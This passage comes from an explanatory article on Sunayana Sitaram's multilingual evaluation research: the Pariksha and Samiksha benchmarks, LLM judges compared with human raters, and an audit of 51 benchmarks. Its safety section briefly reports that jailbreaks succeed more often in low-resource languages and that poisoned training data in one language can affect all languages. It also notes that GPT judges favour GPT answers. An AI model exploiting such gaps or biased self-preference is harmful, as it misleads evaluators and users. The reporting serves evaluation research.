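| English | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Japanese | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Bengali | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 was much better at detecting invented facts than at judging whether a sentence sounded natural. Its ratings of naturalness matched people's ratings more closely in Swahili than in Japanese, although Japanese has far more text online. Developers therefore can't assume that a language model will evaluate text well in a language just because that language has plenty of data.

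The attempt to produce bad summaries only partly succeeded. People gave the top mark for natural language to 62% of the deliberately bad summaries and 65% of the good ones. They also found invented content almost as often in the good summaries (27%) as in the bad ones (30%).

The judges' explanations were also often poor. PaLM2 marked down a Chinese summary for adding nothing new to the original article, although summaries aren't supposed to add information. *MM-Eval* (2024), a benchmark by other researchers for testing multilingual judges, similarly warns against assuming that a model that judges well in English will do so in other languages.

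### Pariksha: 90,000 human judgements

By 2024 developers had released about 30 models for Indian languages, but there was no good way to compare them. Most Indian-language benchmarks were translated from English and so rarely tested local knowledge. Many benchmarks were also already in the models' training data. Sitaram's team started Pariksha, whose name means "exam" in Hindi, to collect new judgements.

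The team worked with Karya, a social enterprise that began at Microsoft Research India and pays people across the country to produce and check data. Sitaram described it as an "ethical data company". Two of the six researchers on the Pariksha paper were affiliated with Karya.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 30 models in ten Indian languages, or 29 models according to Microsoft's project page. The evaluation used about 90,000 judgements by people and 30,000 by an LLM judge. Raters either chose the better of two answers or scored a single answer.

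OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3 70B did best in most of the languages. Sitaram had said that models adapted to Indian languages usually improved on the open models they were built from, but evidently not by enough to outperform the strongest general models.

People and the LLM judge agreed fairly well on which of two answers was better, but less well when scoring single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. The team's LITMUS predictor had likewise been better at comparisons than at exact scores. Watts and colleagues also found that the judge, a GPT model, favoured answers from GPT models. This bias could have helped GPT-4o place near the top of the ranking, which is a good reason to have human judgements alongside the automated ones.

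A follow-up, *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (2024), tested 24 models on questions that patients had sent to a chatbot about cataract surgery. The models used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. Unlike translated exam questions, questions like these show what people actually ask, and models are less likely to have been trained on them.

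### Who should have the last word?

In the 2024 interview, Sitaram said that people should remain the "ultimate authority" in evaluation. Pariksha had people and an LLM judge rate the same answers so that the team could see where the judge went wrong and improve it. She hoped the judge would eventually handle the cases it was good at and pass the rest to people.

The case for relying more on automated scoring, which Sitaram's own team set out in 2023, is that it costs less and is faster than human rating. The company that supplied the team's raters paid them between $14 and $30 an hour, and each text needed three raters. With GPT-4, the team could score thousands of texts without recruiting anyone, and the model gave identical scores when they repeated a request five times. Pariksha needed about 9,000 human judgements per language. At that rate, covering the roughly 6,000 languages that Sitaram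 said nobody had tested would take more than 50 million judgements, and many of those languages have no written form.

Human raters also make mistakes. In one METAL example, an article reported that a president had condemned an incident, but the Hindi summary said he had praised it. GPT-4 and PaLM2 gave the summary zero for how well it did its task, while all three human raters gave it full marks, although one commented that its quality was very bad.

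Dividing the work between people and LLMs as Sitaram proposed therefore depends on knowing what each does well in a given language. Hada and colleagues recommended checking an LLM judge against human ratings in every language before using it. This is affordable in Hindi or Japanese but much harder in languages with few available raters, where automated scoring would save the most money and its mistakes are hardest to catch.

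## Evaluation with communities, and her present role (2025–2026)

Pariksha relied on native speakers to score models' answers. In 2025 Sitaram and her colleagues began asking speakers to write the questions too, and they asked non-profit groups what those questions should be about. They called the project Samiksha, from a Sanskrit word for careful analysis. Microsoft Research India worked on it with Karya, which recruited the workers, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that wants the public to have more say in how AI is tested and governed.

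### The Samiksha pilot

The team first tried the method on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam between June and August 2025. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot in three phases. Sitaram and Kalika Bali were among its eight authors.

In the first phase, researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations (CSOs), non-profit groups that work directly with communities. Four already ran health chatbots. The researchers had planned to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but the groups took part unpaid and could spare only a few hours, so the interviews became open conversations. One group favoured reassuring, even slightly optimistic answers that sent the user to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. From the interviews the team drew up eight topics, including maternal health,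 chronic conditions and elderly care, plus a ninth category for everything else.

In the second phase, 15 data workers, five for each language, wrote 810 questions that they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They earned ten rupees a question. Coordinators discouraged questions that read like textbook exercises.

One Hindi question is about what a family should do when the older women say a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth, but the hospital doctors stop them. A translated medical exam might well cover when breastfeeding should begin, but it would be much less likely to cover what to do when the grandmothers and the doctors disagree. A model could know the medical facts and still give this family a useless answer.

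The workers also adapted 260 English questions from a real chatbot's logs into each language. The team left these out of the scoring because many made little sense outside the original conversation. The pilot therefore tested models on questions that people could imagine asking, which Hamna and colleagues acknowledge tended to be less urgent than those users ask in practice.

For the third phase, Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, each answered all 810 questions. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and separately chose the better of two answers. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, used as LLM judges, did the same two tasks.

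On average, people and LLM judges ranked the models in roughly the same order, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. They agreed far less about individual answers. The correlation between people's scores and either judge's was about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, while the two judges correlated with each other at 0.40. Both judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, while people took marks off for missing information, small factual errors and awkward language. In direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3 and GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. When Sarvam-M acted as judge, it chose Qwen3 most often and did not favour its own answers.

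These figures probably overstate how poorly the LLM judges performed. The analysis compared them with people and with each other, but it did not measure how much people disagreed among themselves, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between raters. The workers also said they found accuracy hard to judge. None of them was recruited as a medical expert, and the team had written no reference answers, so a fluent but wrong answer could have scored well.

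The 15 question writers were between 19 and 36 years old. Eleven were women, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. They were well placed to notice unnatural Kannada, but less able to represent older people or the rural and low-income people whom many CSOs serve. Sample questions also influenced the writers. For example, one about snakebite led to several about rat bites.

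Hamna and colleagues describe the gap between people and LLM judges as a "population-level" difference because their statistical tests gave clear results. But the thousands of scores came from 23 people, so they mainly show what those people think.

### The full benchmark

*Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) describes the larger version, which has 23,785 questions on health, law, education and finance in Indian English and ten other Indian languages. The team consulted 14 CSOs. Native speakers made about 150,000 assessments, up from the 100,000 given on Sitaram's staff page in February 2026.

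Sitaram had planned an even broader evaluation. In *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, her slides for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in late 2025, she also listed agriculture and culture as subjects and expected to test about 30 models, but the final number was 17. She planned a leaderboard for February 2026. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the partners intended to launch the project at the summit in New Delhi that month.

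The leaderboards appeared in the project's report on Karya's evaluation site. The report cites a document its authors consulted on 13 February 2026, so they finished the report no earlier than that day. This fits the plan but doesn't prove that they published within the month.

After the pilot, the team asked people whether they would trust an answer instead of asking them to rate its accuracy. People also ticked specific faults, such as bad grammar or excessive length, and said how well the answer reflected their local context. An answer with no faults in a category got three points, one fault reduced this to two, and two or more reduced it to one.

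The ranking depended heavily on who did the scoring and how, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 show:

| Method | Top model | Place of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring single answers | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Last of 14 |
| People choosing between two answers | Gemma-3-27B | 2nd of 14 |
| LLM judges scoring single answers | GPT-5 | 1st of 17 |
| LLM judges choosing between two answers | GPT-5 | 1st of 14 |

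Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that LLM judges reward a style of writing that people don't. That can't be the whole explanation, since people ranked GPT-5 second when they chose between two answers. The fault-counting rule may have contributed. GPT-5's answers were often long and full of jargon, and a reader could mark both as faults and still prefer the answer. The margins were also small, with only 0.25 points separating the first model from the last on a scale from 1 to 3.

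Giving the LLM judges some examples of human scores brought their judgments closer to people's. With the examples, the Sarvam-M judge ranked GPT-5 sixth instead of first. The Qwen3 judge was already closer to people's judgments and improved only a little.

Models differed most in local knowledge. Some answered Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh, recommending Bangladeshi payment services or citing Bangladeshi labour law. This assumption was reasonable because the prompts gave no location and Bangladesh has more Bengali speakers than India, but the answers didn't help Indian users. In Gujarati, raters noticed word-for-word translations of English idioms such as "stepping stone".

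The team also held workshops with 11 experts from six CSOs, who raised problems that the workers' scores could miss. The health experts objected to answers that suggested yoga or home remedies alongside a visit to the doctor, because a frightened patient may choose the alternative and delay treatment. An expert from Nagaland, in India's north-east, said models kept recommending digital and AI courses when many young people there hoped to move to a city and train in beauty and spa work.

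Hindi and Assamese speakers wrote different questions, and different people scored the answers, so a model's higher average in Hindi doesn't show that it is better at Hindi than at Assamese. The results are more reliable for comparing models within one language.

### An audit of 51 benchmarks

In October 2026 Sitaram and three colleagues looked at how other researchers build multilingual tests. Their paper, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, covers 51 benchmarks, which together have 242 datasets in 219 languages. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract details from each benchmark's documentation and then checked them by hand.

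Much of the analysis counts each dataset once per language, so a dataset available in 15 languages counts 15 times. By this measure, 56% of the material is translated from English, 36% was written in the language itself and 8% is partially adapted. Only 35% of the datasets are translations, but these tend to cover more languages than the original datasets do.

Those two percentages illustrate the paper's main argument, that wide coverage and local validity are in tension. A team can add a language to an English test just by translating it, but questions rooted in local life require new writers, and often new subjects, for each language. The audit found that the benchmarks with the most languages were the least grounded in local culture. It cites Samiksha as a good example of a locally grounded benchmark, though it is not among the 51 audited.

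Sitaram and her co-authors conclude that researchers should accept some variation between languages and stop expecting one uniform test to work everywhere. Translated tests are still useful because every language has the same questions, so a large drop in scores from English to Assamese is at least a warning sign. Samiksha can't provide that comparison.

Coverage is also uneven. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 languages with the least data typically have tests for one to three. Many languages appear in only one dataset, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. It reports 48 of 219 languages as 37%, but 48 is 22% of 219. The abstract gives 36%, which would mean about 79 languages. The rest of the paper doesn't show which number is wrong, so the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 37%.

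Safety testing is especially scarce, accounting for about 1% of the entries for languages in the lowest resource class and 7% for those in the highest. The team also read the documentation for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Eight reported no multilingual benchmarks, and only four gave multilingual safety results: Tiny Aya and Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. The other developers may have run such tests, but outsiders can't check unpublished results.

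The audit also returned to contamination, using a newer method that compares how a model handles the original wording of a test item with how it handles nine paraphrases. A model that has memorised the item should do better on the original. The method flagged 68% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, a test from 2019, and none on MILU, an Indian benchmark from November 2024. The audit presents this as evidence that older, better-known tests carry more risk. Timing explains part of the difference, though, because four of the seven models came out before MILU or within about a month of it and so had little chance to train on it.

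The new method flagged only 1.2% of pairs on FLORES, a translation benchmark, whereas the 2024 shuffling test had flagged all seven models. The two methods evidently detect different things. The newer one may also miss contamination in low-resource languages, where the LLM that writes the paraphrases is less reliable.

### Safety outside English

In her NeurIPS slides, Sitaram treats safety as part of the same gap between English and other languages. She cites research that models produce more toxic text in low-resource languages and carry stereotypes from one language into another. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, also succeed more often in these languages. Harmful material planted in the training data for one language can affect a model's behaviour in all languages.

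Most of the studies she cites date from 2023 and 2024, and newer results are mixed. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology reports that every model it tested refused all the harmful prompts in its Indian-language safety test. This may mean that developers have dealt with straightforward harmful requests in those languages, or that the prompts were too easy. The same models scored between 20% and 100% on a separate safety test about India's digital public services.

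Safety also involves more than refusing bad requests. The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of a woman who writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want to send him to jail and asks how she can stay safe. The chatbot replies in English, citing the domestic violence law and telling her how to apply to a magistrate. The reply cites a real law and would probably pass an ordinary benchmark, but it ignores her dilemma and the language she wrote in. A better reply would offer her a confidential helpline, or explain that a court can order her husband not to harm her without jailing him.

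In the slides, Sitaram recommends building a separate benchmark for each language and culture, with the intended users' help where possible. She advises against assembling tests from web pages or older benchmarks, and recommends using LLM judges sparingly, after checking them against human judgments. If important decisions will depend on the results, she advises against releasing the benchmark. Withholding it would protect it from contamination, but outsiders would have to trust the scores without being able to check them. This is hard to reconcile with her audit, which criticises developers for publishing too little.

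In February 2025, Sitaram gave an invited talk to the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI. Her staff page lists the talk but not its subject. She later joined the core programme committee for the research symposium at the India AI Impact Summit.

The summit also produced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. One of them, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", calls for AI systems that work "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". Sitaram's documented role was in the symposium, and no source on the summit credits her with drafting the commitment.

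The commitment is worded loosely enough that a company could translate an English exam into 50 languages, publish the scores and say that it had kept its promise. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* mentions the commitment with approval but warns that multilingual evaluation could become "performative", giving an appearance of inclusion while hiding weak support. It recommends that developers use a standard reporting card that lists the datasets for each language and accounts for contamination, and that communities help define the tasks and what counts as a failure, as the CSOs did in Samiksha. The audit's figure of four releases out of 23 does not show whether the commitment has worked, because the sample goes back to 2024, but researchers could repeat the count on later models to see whether anything has changed.

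### Training data, misgendering and product work

Sitaram also works to reduce the problems her evaluations reveal. Her team has released Updesh, a dataset of about eight million synthetic training examples in 13 Indian languages, according to Microsoft Research. Developers can use it in post-training, when they teach a model to follow instructions. Synthetic data is much cheaper than human writing, but it can reproduce patterns from the model that generated it, such as the phrasing translated too closely from English that Samiksha's raters disliked.

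She also co-led a project on misgendering, or referring to someone as the wrong gender. The problem takes a different form in each language. Hindi, for example, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she" but usually marks gender on the verb, so a rule about English pronouns would miss most mistakes in Hindi. The team worked with native speakers of 42 languages to design guardrails, or restrictions on what a model may produce. Microsoft Research reports that these reduced misgendering without making the models' answers worse, and that the project won an internal award.

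Sitaram's NeurIPS slides give her title as Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research India, and the October 2026 audit still lists the lab as her affiliation. According to her staff page in early 2026, she was building a team of applied scientists in Bangalore and had contributed to Microsoft's policy on languages in its products. Some of her research has gone into the Microsoft 365 Copilots, the company's AI assistants for office work, which support 52 languages. Microsoft also makes some of the models she evaluates, including Phi-4, one of the 17 models evaluated in Samiksha.
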